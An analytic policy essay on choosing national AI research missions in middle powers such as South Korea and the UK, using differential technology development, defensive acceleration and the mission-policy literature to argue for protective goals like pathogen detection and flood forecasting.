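# How middle powers can steer national AI missions toward biosecurity, disaster prediction and resilient infrastructure

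## Missions, middle powers and the order in which technologies arrive

National AI missions are public programmes in which a government sets a specific target and a deadline, then combines funding, data, computing power, rules and its own purchasing to meet them. Suppose a government can afford two of four proposed missions: faster drug discovery, humanoid robots, better flood forecasting, and early detection of dangerous pathogens. A minister could defend any of them on familiar grounds such as jobs, exports or public health. Timing is another ground, because some technologies make others less dangerous, but only if people have them early enough.

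A government's mission portfolio is all the missions it funds at one time. It makes sense to judge them together because engineers and computing time used for robots are not available for flood forecasts, and because one mission can create a risk that another could reduce. The choice is hardest for middle powers, which are countries such as the UK, South Korea, Japan, Canada and France that have real research and state capacity but cannot match American or Chinese spending on AI. The United States could run all four missions and several more, but a middle power may have money for only two.

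Flood forecasting and pathogen detection are protective missions because their main effect is to help people prevent, detect, withstand or recover from harm. Developing humanoid robots is not a protective mission. Whether drug discovery is protective depends on the target. A mission to have antiviral drugs ready for the next pandemic would count, but a mission to bring more medicines of any kind to market mostly would not. Drug discovery is also probably the clearest of the four examples of dual use, where a technology can provide protection or ordinary benefits but can also be used to cause harm. Software that predicts how a molecule will act on the body could help someone find a poison.

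### Differential technology development

People have long hoped to make harm impractical by spreading the means of protection. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who developed siege defence techniques and taught them to cities under attack. The modern version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

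*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, and needs neither rare materials nor large factories, somebody in a world of many independent states will probably build it despite a ban. An imperfect ban may still be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, where a single breach could kill everyone. Bostrom argued that governments can still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for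 as long as possible.

The aim is to shift the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it. A development that helps attackers and defenders equally leaves the balance unchanged. Bostrom treated such developments as neutral for security, except for work by countries "we identify as responsible".

For years the idea circulated mainly among people who study catastrophic risk. *Differential technology development* (2022) brought it into the academic literature on responsible innovation, which had mostly dealt with one technology at a time. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg took climate policy as their model because governments had deliberately brought low-emission technologies forward. They asked funders and regulators to look across a portfolio of technologies, find those that reduce the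 risk from others, and change the timing so that the protective ones come first. They called the idea a principle when they announced the preprint, but its revised abstract more modestly describes it as one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance. The journal version appeared in July 2024 under a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*. In every version, the approach works only where someone can both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing.

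Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three types of protective technology. A safety technology, such as carbon capture equipment at a fossil-fuel power station, modifies the risky technology itself. A defensive technology reduces the danger from the risky technology without modifying it; Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags. A substitute technology, such as solar panels that replace a coal plant, gives the same benefit with less risk. The categories can overlap, since a crumple zone protects passengers as an airbag does but is arguably a change to the car.

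Safety technologies need the cooperation of whoever builds or runs the risky technology, and that cooperation can be slow. In the 1960s the US government required coded locks on nuclear weapons, but the armed forces resented them, delayed adopting them for years and may even have set the codes to a row of zeros. A middle power can use a defensive technology, such as a pathogen detector, without the consent of the people who create the danger, many of whom may live in another country.

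Flood forecasting doesn't fit any of the three types exactly, because floods are a natural danger and not a technological one. *Differential technological development*, a summary of the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a later, wider definition from Bostrom that includes dangers "posed by nature or by other technologies". But Bostrom still had threats to human survival in mind, and floods are far less severe. The case for a flood mission therefore depends more on how many people get a warning they can use than on beating a rival technology.

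### If every technology arrives in the end

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. If so, the order in which technologies arrive might seem unimportant, since cutting the budget for one line of research would only delay the result. Researchers would get there by an indirect route, or general progress would make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

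Bostrom did not present the conjecture as certain. It is false if some possible capability is too hard to reach even with unlimited effort, or if people never develop something they could have developed. Sandberg grants that nobody will ever build most of the machines that are possible in principle, but thinks the relevant question is whether a civilisation can get a significant capability when someone in it wants one.

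In *Superintelligence* (2014), which the forum summary quotes at length, Bostrom argued that even if the conjecture is true, it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, and that funding can change all of these. As a historical example, Sandberg argues that there is no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages began. Had vaccines come first, he argues, they would have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the New World.

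A mission can reduce the risk of disaster by bringing protection forward, even if it doesn't delay the dangerous technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous capability becomes widely available in 2031 and full protection against it is in general use from 2036. If the chance of a disaster is 2 per cent in each of the five unprotected years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Bringing the protection forward by two years reduces this to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, and bringing it forward by five years leaves no unprotected years.

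The two-year gain counts only if the mission caused it. Additionality is the share of a result that would not have come about in the same period without the mission. The completion conjecture makes this test hard to pass, because it applies to protective technologies too. Bostrom noticed that scientists call it futile to cut research funds, since others will do the work anyway, but hardly ever call it futile to increase them, although the same argument applies. If a middle power pays for a pathogen detector that foreign firms would have sold in the same year, it has not changed the order in which technologies arrive.

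There is some evidence that government spending can make technologies arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but Sandberg considers them bad examples because each took a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power looks more relevant to a middle power. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a ninth of the starting price. Persistent investment during the years when solar could not compete brought the price down for later buyers in every country.

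### Defensive acceleration, adaptation and resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, leads a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favours technologies that help defence more than attack, and adds a condition absent from Bostrom's definition that they should not give more power to central authorities, which are often a source of risk themselves. This condition is in slight tension with national missions, because central authorities choose them, but a mission can still produce tools that anyone may inspect and run. The programme has some backing outside cryptocurrency. According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, whose co-founder Matt Clifford helped lead the UK's AI Safety Summit, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's earlier essay on d/acc.

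Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers can recognise the new virus within a day of its sequencing. The outbreak dies away even if only 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. The figures are fictional, but the scenario shows why invention is only part of the job. How much protection a population gets depends on deployment share, the share of people needing a protective tool who use it, so a detector that works in one laboratory in 2031 does not protect a town until it arrives there in 2040.

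*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) addresses what to do after a risky capability has spread. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, that is, without changing which systems exist or who has them. Adaptation plays the same role in climate policy, where it limits the damage from the warming that still happens, while mitigation cuts emissions. The paper's framework divides the path to harm into five stages (development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact), and adaptation acts on the last three.

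A criminal might use a language model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff names and addresses harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and restrict access to sensitive files so that the attack fails, which is defence. It can also plant misleading documents among the real ones so that a successful theft does less damage, which is a form of remedy.

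Bernardi and colleagues want more work on adaptation because controlling AI at its source gets harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and within two years Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of the price. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders access to the most capable systems while everyone else has only weaker ones, so that defenders can, for instance, find and repair software flaws before attackers use them.

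In their account, resilience is the capacity to keep adapting by identifying and assessing risks, finding and comparing responses, putting the best ones in place, measuring the effect and starting again. A broader definition, which also suits floods and power cuts, is the capacity of a society or system to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm. Knowledge alone does not make a society resilient, as shown by the decades societies took to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. If a flood mission produced an accurate model but no agency could act on its warnings, the country would remain about as exposed as before.

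### Protection and military defence

A protective mission differs from a military defence programme, though using the word "defence" for both can obscure this. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against long-range missiles. Many analysts argued that, although the shield looked purely defensive, a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and the Soviet Union might respond rashly. Conversely, nuclear forces held back for retaliation are weapons of mass killing, but their purpose is to prevent nuclear war. Whether such systems reduce risk depends on doctrine, institutions and what the rival believes. Flood warnings largely avoid this problem, because warning one town does not make the next town less safe.

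Even a technology with a civilian purpose can be used to do harm. Nielsen gives the example of a vaccine, which can become an instrument of attack if its owner denies it to others. More broadly, Nielsen argues that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, especially when the technologies do not yet exist. Fire-resistant building materials clearly are, but opinion is divided on brain-computer interfaces. In 2002, Bostrom's list of technologies to accelerate included surveillance and superintelligence, which many people today would rather delay. This disagreement seems to be a serious difficulty for anyone choosing missions years in advance. Nielsen proposes repeated assessment by independent people with different backgrounds, which is sensible but only a partial remedy.

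### Speeding up without slowing down

Bostrom's definition covers both speeding up some technologies and slowing others, and choosing missions mostly achieves the first. A government that picks flood forecasting and pathogen detection speeds those up, but it seldom slows humanoid robots, because firms and other governments can fund what one country leaves out.

Sandberg explains the imbalance through the unilateralist's curse. If many actors can each release a harmful technology, and each judges independently whether to do so, the chance that at least one misjudges and releases it approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. With twenty actors and a 5 per cent chance of error each, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The same logic benefits society when the technology is beneficial, because one funder who sees its value is enough to get it started. A middle power can therefore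 begin a protective project without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

Trying to slow dangerous technology can be worthwhile. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. But bans work through laws and treaties, and a mission programme is a poor replacement for them. The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling is that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, protective tools will take too long to build, and governments must restrain the dangerous systems as well. In response, he favoured legal liability and, if that proved too weak, an international ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. A government cannot obtain either by choosing one mission over another.

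## What national AI missions are chosen for now

Before a government can steer its AI missions towards protection, it needs to know how far they already serve it. South Korea and the UK are good test cases because both have published dated targets for AI in science and some of their reasons for choosing them. South Korea has twelve missions, and the UK began with one. None of the thirteen has protection as its purpose, and the selection criteria largely explain why.

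### How to audit a portfolio

An audit starts with a list of missions, and compiling it takes some judgement because governments use the word "mission" loosely. A programme with a dated public target belongs on the list, whatever its official name. In spring 2026 Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, offered grants of £25,000 to £50,000 for early work on frontier AI under "four strategic missions". The Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK's next wave of Frontier AI* gives "AI-enabled health and life sciences" as one of the four. An auditor would leave that one out because it is a field of work with no target or deadline.

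For each mission, the auditor records the budget, the owner and the selection criteria. The budget needs the most care because the figure may be a ceiling, include projects that were already planned, or count free services from companies as cash. The owner is whoever can change the target or stop the work, which is not always the minister who announced the mission. The criteria should come from the document in which the government explained its choice, since a minister can later defend almost any mission as good for humanity.

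The last step is to code each mission, and the best basis is its published target, because the people running the mission have to deliver it. A mission is protective by purpose if meeting its target requires reducing a particular harm. "Warn every household on a flood plain six hours ahead by 2030" would qualify. A mission is protective as a by-product if its target doesn't mention a particular harm, but success would probably reduce one anyway or give people a new means of protection. Any other mission is neutral.

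Offence-relevance works better as a separate mark, because a mission can both protect people and create danger. A mission is offence-relevant if its success would make it easier or cheaper for people to cause serious deliberate harm that they cannot cause today. Faster drug discovery, for example, is protective as a by-product and also offence-relevant. The mark is only a reason to look more closely, because an auditor cannot tell from a mission's target whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

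Two people who apply this rule will sometimes disagree, most often about how indirect a protective effect can be and still count. A solar panel that replaces a coal plant is a substitute technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' scheme, so it does reduce a danger, but a ministry may want the panel mainly for its export value. A generous coder could also call all medical research protective, so the audit below counts a medical mission as protective by purpose only if its target names a threat such as a pandemic. Ideally, two people would code the list separately and publish both versions, including how much the count changes under the more generous reading.

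### South Korea's K-Moonshot

K-Moonshot, a programme of South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, aims to double the productivity of the country's researchers by 2030 and complete twelve national missions by 2035. The ministry announced it in February 2026, confirmed the missions in March and appointed a director for each one in May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches "K-Moonshot" Project with Official Ceremony*. The directors have authority over everything from choosing research tasks to bringing results to market, although some may serve only part-time. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, heads the task force that monitors them.

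The table gives a code for each mission. The targets come from the Korean news site Digital Today, which described only some of them. The other codes are based on the missions' titles and could change if the full wording were available.

| Mission | Target | Director's institution | Code | Offence-relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Make drug development ten times faster | Hanyang University | By-product | Yes |
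| Brain-machine interfaces | Commercialise brain implants | Korea University | Neutral | No |
| Nuclear power | Coded from title (small reactors for ships) | Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | By-product | Debatable |
| Nuclear fusion | Build a small demonstration reactor and generate power | Korea Institute of Fusion Energy | By-product | No |
| Solar cells | Coded from title | Sungkyunkwan University | By-product | No |
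| Humanoids | Coded from title | Daedong Robotics | Neutral | Debatable |
| Physical AI | Develop general-purpose models and computing at home | Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation | Neutral | Debatable |
| Space | Demonstrate core technologies for a data centre in space | Korea Aerospace Research Institute | Neutral | No |
| Materials | Coded from title | Korea Institute of Materials Science | Neutral | No |
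| AI scientists | Coded from title | A private company | Neutral | Yes |
| Semiconductors | Coded from title | Seoul National University | Neutral | No |
| Quantum | Coded from title | Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Neutral | Yes |

On this coding, none of the twelve missions is protective by purpose, four are protective as a by-product and eight are neutral. Nuclear power, fusion and solar cells would be protective by purpose only on the most generous reading, which treats clean energy as protection against climate change. The fusion team, though, could build its reactor and generate power without anyone closing a coal plant. A strict coding that ignored substitutes would leave new drugs as the only mission protective as a by-product.

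Three missions are marked as clearly having offensive uses. Drug-discovery software is dual-use, an AI system that plans experiments could plan them for a weapon, and a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. The debatable cases depend on military use. Physical AI, for instance, controls machines in the real world, and both armies and factories want such machines.

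Of the 12 directors, five come from universities, four from public research institutes, two from companies and one from a research funding agency. None comes from an organization that would have to use a protective tool, such as a disaster agency or a public health service. This is unsurprising given the missions, but it means no director has an obvious professional reason to push a mission toward protection.

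The ministry gave one budget figure for the whole project, about 500 billion won. Its head of research policy, Kim Sungsoo, said in Asia Business Daily's *Korea Launches Its Own 'Genesis Mission'* that this was the combined total "as of next year", meaning 2027, for projects under feasibility review, others in planning and newly planned ones. Some of this research might well have gone ahead without K-Moonshot, so the new money is probably less than 500 billion won. The figure is separate from the government's overall AI budget. For example, the state is buying large numbers of advanced processors, and the ministry plans to set aside about 8,000 of them for AI in science.

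The ministry's main reason for choosing these twelve missions was economic. Digital Today describes them as necessary for "a major leap in national competitiveness" and too difficult for a single ministry or research institute. Officials also worried about a widening gap with the United States and China, and presented K-Moonshot as a Korean version of the American Genesis Mission. The White House announced Genesis in November 2025 as an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, led jointly by the federal government and large technology companies. According to Asia Business Daily, it has 26 grand challenges, including fusion and quantum computing, which are both on the South Korean list too.

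A country that copies a richer country's list of missions is likely to add less to what would be achieved anyway, because American laboratories may reach the same results first. Copying may still make sense for South Korea, which would rather build its own reactors and robots than import them, but this benefits its industry and does little to protect people.

Later advice to the ministry accepted the list of missions. In June 2026 the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a South Korean research body, recommended a special law to guarantee the directors' autonomy and give their missions priority in the budget. Hong Seong-ju, a senior research fellow at the institute, argued that success depends "not on 'what to do' but on 'how to break through'" (quoted in Koo, 2026, *STEPI outlines execution strategy for K-Moonshot project's success*). His view is reasonable if the twelve missions are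 the right ones. If they aren't, a law that gives them budget priority would make it harder to add a protective mission later.

South Korea funds AI for disaster prediction through a much smaller programme. In June 2026 the same ministry launched a project to build specialised AI models in six fields, with 22.5 billion won for 2026 to 2029, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Power Bio, Nuclear Fusion, and Secondary Batteries*. A team at Pohang University of Science and Technology will combine climate and disaster data to analyse heatwaves, floods and earthquakes in Korea, which is a protective purpose. A team at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology will automate safety assessments for new reactors. Coders could disagree about whether that work is protective or a way to get reactors approved faster. The other four teams work on drug responses, new materials, fusion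 plasma and batteries.

If the six teams share the money equally, the disaster model will receive 3.75 billion won over four years, less than 1 per cent of the K-Moonshot figure. The ministry expects the six models to give South Korea a technological lead in strategic fields and to spur K-Moonshot. But K-Moonshot has no mission on disasters, so it is unclear which of its directors would take up the disaster model.

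### The UK's AI for Science Strategy

British ministers chose fields before they chose missions. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) allocates up to £137 million to AI-based research, out of £2 billion for the government's wider AI plan between 2026 and 2030. The strategy doesn't state how much of the £137 million is for missions, and the money also has to cover other work. It is a small part of public spending on AI research. UKRI, the main public research funder, which is helping to deliver the £137 million, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The chosen fields can also receive large sums without having a mission. The energy department, for instance, is paying for Sunrise, which the government expects to be the world's most powerful AI supercomputer for fusion research.

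The strategy has five priority areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. Ministers chose them for existing British strength, fit with wider government strategy (including the industrial strategy) and the opportunity for AI to speed up progress. In the introduction, they say better weather forecasts and flood predictions "could safeguard national infrastructure and improve food security", but neither weather nor flooding became a priority area.

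This matters because the UK government bases both its missions and its allocation of computing time on the priority areas. Any researcher who wants to use AI can apply for up to 10,000 processor hours over three months on the national supercomputers. Teams in the priority areas can apply for between 200,000 and 1 million hours over six months. For mission projects, the government offers up to 1.4 million hours in two weeks, or about 80 per cent of the available capacity. A flood-forecasting team outside the five areas could therefore request only a small fraction of what a fusion team could.

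The first mission is to produce trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. Under the coding rule it is protective as a by-product, because scientists could meet the target with a drug unrelated to pandemics, such as one for arthritis. A coder could argue that it is protective by purpose, since ministers also expect the new methods to be available against a pandemic. The mission gets an offence mark for the same reason as its South Korean counterpart.

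Ministers promised to launch "a handful" of further missions in 2026. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone has chosen them. Under the strategy, UKRI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were to choose the missions, but a new government abolished DSIT in July. It moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department, according to its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet does not mention the AI for Science missions. Two weeks later, members of parliament were still asking ministers where DSIT's teams would end up, Times Higher Education reported in *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

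The Cabinet Office and the business department now appear to share the work. In November they jointly announced a public investment in Potential Sciences, a start-up that uses AI to design medicines. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) quotes the AI minister, the science minister and Lord Vallance, who signed the 2025 strategy as science minister and now chairs the prime minister's AI taskforce. AI drug design evidently still has support at the top of government, but it is much less clear who could approve a second mission or drop the first.

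### How the criteria produce these lists

The two countries have thirteen missions in total. Five are protective as a by-product and eight are neutral. Four of the thirteen carry an offence mark. Two countries are too few to generalise to all middle powers, but nothing about how these two arrived at this mix looks peculiar to them.

South Korea chose its missions for competitiveness, and the UK chose its missions for existing strength and industrial fit. These criteria favour products that a country's firms can sell. A flood warning is valuable mostly because it prevents damage, and the agency that issues it earns little or nothing. A protective technology can still pass a commercial test if it has paying customers. For example, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) backs six technologies, including cyber security, for their potential to grow the economy and increase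 the country's strategic advantage. Cyber security has paying customers because firms want to protect themselves against hackers, but nobody buys a national pathogen detection network for private use.

The UK's definition of a mission further limits targets to those that can be reached "through breakthrough scientific progress enabled by AI". This suits problems where the main obstacle is a lack of scientific knowledge, but excludes those where a good tool exists and few of the people who need it have it. Many protective tools probably reach too few people. A mission to get existing flood forecasts to every household at risk might save more lives than one to build a better forecasting model, but it would not qualify because it involves no scientific breakthrough.

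Four of the UK's five priority areas (fusion, materials, medicine and quantum) have a counterpart in K-Moonshot, even though choosing by national strength should produce different lists for different countries. The two countries may simply be strong in the same fields, but it seems at least as likely that governments are watching each other and drawing on the same stock of promising technologies. None of the published criteria covers which harm a mission would reduce or whether the protection would arrive before the danger.

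The five by-product missions should not be dismissed, because general research can pay off in an emergency. The UK government points out that a Covid-19 vaccine based on mRNA was available in 63 days because scientists had already developed the technology for other conditions. But this is a single success, picked out afterwards, and it does not show how often general research turns out to be useful for protection. When protection is only a by-product of a mission, nobody is responsible for making sure it is ready when people need it.

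Governments choose differently when they start from a problem. UKRI's R&D Missions Accelerator Programme, a £500 million fund that is not specific to AI, works with a minister or another senior figure to define a problem and then turns it into measurable challenges. *Applied research towards social goals* (Westlake, 2026) describes one £10 million programme within the fund that has a clearly protective purpose, preventing violence against women and girls. Westlake heads one of UKRI's research councils and so is not a neutral observer, but the difference in method is real. Starting from a problem does not guarantee a protective result, since the same fund also supports challenges on diagnosing dementia faster and reducing peak energy demand.

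The UK has also chosen some of its AI spending by starting from threats. In October 2026 the government announced £165 million for AI in biosecurity, £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical computer systems. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justifies the spending on the grounds that infrastructure, public services and businesses need to be resilient to cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. Together these sums come to £295 million, more than twice the ceiling for the whole AI for Science Strategy. An audit that counted only official missions would miss this spending and understate the UK's interest in protection.

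All three programmes have a protective purpose, but it is doubtful whether they count as missions. The largest item is £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the lab's first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It does not specify how much earlier or faster, or by what date.

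## Is a mission the right instrument? The evidence so far

The case for British ministers giving the AI Biosecurity Lab a dated target depends on what a mission adds to other policy tools, and economists disagree about that. A government that wants better pathogen detectors could instead give grants for projects that researchers propose, offer a prize to the first team whose detector passes a test, require hospitals to install detectors, or buy one already on sale.

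### The argument over missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of missions. In *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018), she argues that governments must create and shape markets as well as step in where markets fail. The conventional view covers only the second role, which includes funding research that firms neglect because rivals would copy the results. Suppose no firm makes pathogen detectors for schools because no school can afford them. Through a mission, a government could fund the research, write the safety standard and promise to buy the first ten thousand detectors.

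The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich governments, lists the expected benefits of missions in *Forging New Frontiers in Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (2025). A mission sends a stable signal, so a firm can hire engineers in the belief that the government will still want the product in ten years. It also concentrates money and people that would otherwise be spread thinly. Ministries that share a target are less likely to pay for the same work twice or give companies conflicting instructions. They can also support several solutions until it becomes clear which one works. The OECD calls these benefits a "wish list" and adds that "no mission should be held accountable for these promises", even though missions are built around targets.

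The case against missions comes mainly from a group of Swedish economists. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice*, argue that governments rarely know enough to design a mission well. When President Nixon launched the War on Cancer in 1971, leading cancer researchers pointed out that science was nowhere near able to meet its goals. Interest groups can also capture a mission. When Brazil tried to build a world-class shipbuilding industry, trade unions secured generous support for domestic suppliers that could not compete abroad. Governments also tend to ignore what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. Sweden, a country of eight million people at the time, met its target of a million new homes in ten years, but the housing shortage continued, which Henrekson and colleagues blame partly on strict rent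 control. Their other objections are that missions cannot solve problems with many tangled causes, that politicians and officials have interests of their own, that favoured firms keep out competitors, and that subsidised firms take careless risks.

Both sides appeal to the economist Richard Nelson, who asked in 1977 why the United States could put a man on the moon but not teach poor children to read. Nelson blamed a lack of knowledge more than a lack of political will: "there were no clear paths to a solution". The critics conclude that missions suit only well-defined technical problems, while Mazzucato concludes that social problems need a broader kind of mission involving the whole economy. Henrekson and colleagues reply that there is almost no evidence that the broader kind works. They seem to be right so far, although most of those missions are young.

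The OECD argues that missions, as they are run, hardly fit the complaint that they are too top-down and "pick winners". Its earlier study of missions to cut carbon emissions supports this, finding that most work largely from the bottom up, with the partners negotiating the agenda. But the study also found that the missions' objectives often lack focus and that many missions have no measurable target. Vague targets leave industry more freedom, but they also give it less guidance for planning.

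The dispute about self-interest is over public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as consumers and firms do. Mazzucato rejects it for lack of evidence, while Henrekson and colleagues think it naive to assume that policymakers are free of self-interest. A president who declares war on cancer, for example, gets good publicity immediately, whether or not patients later benefit. But capture can happen even without bad motives, because whoever runs a mission has to rely on the organisations that already know the field, and these tend to favour the work they already do. K-Moonshot faces this risk, given where its directors come from.

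Mazzucato and her critics are each partly right about opportunity cost. In *Response to Geoff Mulgan's blog on "Public intellectuals"*, a reply to earlier critics published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, she wrote that she wanted to replace cost-benefit analysis with "more dynamic measures". Some critics accept that the usual methods don't work for a programme that affects the whole economy. But those methods are still usable for a smaller project whose alternatives are easy to name, and a middle power choosing two missions out of four needs some way to compare them.

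The critics would rather leave more to decentralised trial and error, in which firms test many solutions and customers decide which survive. Their argument is least convincing for protective technology with no paying customers. But the lack of customers is only an argument for public money, which could go to grants or purchases instead of a mission.

### What a count of missions can show

Batbaatar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Entrepreneurial State*, collected empirical research on missions by searching academic databases, following citations and adding policy reports. Most of the papers they found were purely conceptual. The other 28 described 49 missions, ranging from the Green Revolution in farming to an attempt to reduce traffic congestion in Singapore. The team recorded each mission's goal, period, main findings and outcome, coding the outcome as success, failure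 or ongoing based on the paper's description.

They coded 29 missions (59 per cent) as ongoing, 16 (33 per cent) as successful and four (8 per cent) as failed. Of the 20 that had ended, 80 per cent had succeeded, but the sample probably contains too many successes. Successful missions last longer, leave better archives and attract more researchers, while agencies have reasons to play down their failures. Scholars may also count a past success such as the Green Revolution as a mission, although nobody called it one at the time. If the literature had missed 20 failures, the true success rate would be 16 out of 40, or 40 per cent.

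Missions also have no common standard of success. Batbaatar and colleagues found no cost-benefit analysis for any of the 49 missions and no attempt to estimate opportunity cost. A mission that met its target could therefore count as a success even if it cost ten times a reasonable price, or if the target would have been met without it.

Coding is better suited to studying how governments design missions, because it is easy to check whether a published goal includes a deadline. Only 25 of the 49 programmes had a deadline. Many of the goals were also impossible to measure, such as to "establish a vital and innovative biotechnology landscape". If a mission must have a dated target, almost half of these programmes were not missions, so even an accurate success rate for all 49 would be little guide to how the actual missions performed.

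Batbaatar and colleagues also report that missions built on technological or agricultural innovation succeeded more often than broad social or ecological ones. This fits Nelson's argument, since engineers can test a rocket more easily than a ministry can test a policy to end homelessness. But the comparison is fragile because it includes only four failures. One was the Metroliner, an American high-speed rail project from the same years as Apollo and just as technical. Another, an Australian-funded scheme to protect Indonesian forests, shrank year by year until it was little more than a demonstration. Sandström co-wrote both this review and the seven reasons against missions, so the two are not independent. The pattern is plausible, but it needs support from other kinds of evidence.

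A larger OECD database held 241 active missions in September 2025, down from 261 in 2024, a drop the OECD attributes to the completion of some early missions. The count measures how popular missions are, not how well they perform. It may even overstate their popularity, because some governments attach the label to ordinary programmes, a practice the OECD calls "mission-washing".

The OECD studied carbon-cutting missions by assembling a database of 101 missions and carrying out 17 detailed case studies. It judged most of them a marked improvement on the usual mix of science and innovation policies, with more ambition, wider collaboration and steadier funding. But coordination across ministries was weaker than promised. Science and innovation authorities led in almost every case, while transport and energy ministries attended meetings but did not commit significant money or use their own powers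 to support the mission. Budgets were enough for research and demonstrations but not for deploying the results widely. These findings are expert judgement, with no comparison group, but the OECD's sympathy for missions makes its criticism more credible.

A protective mission could easily fail in the same way if the agency that needs its results has neither helped pay for them nor agreed to use them. The priorities that governments signal can also change. By 2024 many governments were turning from climate and other social goals to competitiveness and defence, and the closure of DSIT has since left the UK's next AI missions in doubt.

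### What large research programmes caused

Researchers trying to measure a programme's effects need some funding that varied for reasons unrelated to how promising the work was. NASA, for example, gave contracts to firms already good at space technology, and those firms might have grown without the contracts.

Kantor and Whalley (2025) avoided this problem in *Moonshot*. They used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that space travel required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties were already working on those technologies, and compared how these local industries and others grew from 1947 to 1992. Because the list came from Soviet technology, NASA's choice of contractors did not affect it. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the space race began, which supports the comparison.

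Employment, output and capital in the space industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to other industries. The gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties, and the firms grew without becoming much more productive. Each extra dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the figure for government spending in general at 60 to 80 cents.

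These figures are uncertain. In a 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley warned that they were probably underestimating the spread of technology, because they left out NASA's spending at universities and at its own research centres, any benefits abroad and everything outside manufacturing. Their estimate has also changed a great deal. An earlier version of the paper put the return at $2.40 per dollar, according to *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026). The finding that the moon programme did not bring exceptional economic returns looks more reliable than the exact figure.

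In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley said people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. Kantor added that the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas". Though disappointing for anyone hoping for general economic growth, this is encouraging for differential technology development, which aims to speed up chosen technologies. The study did not measure how many years the moon programme saved.

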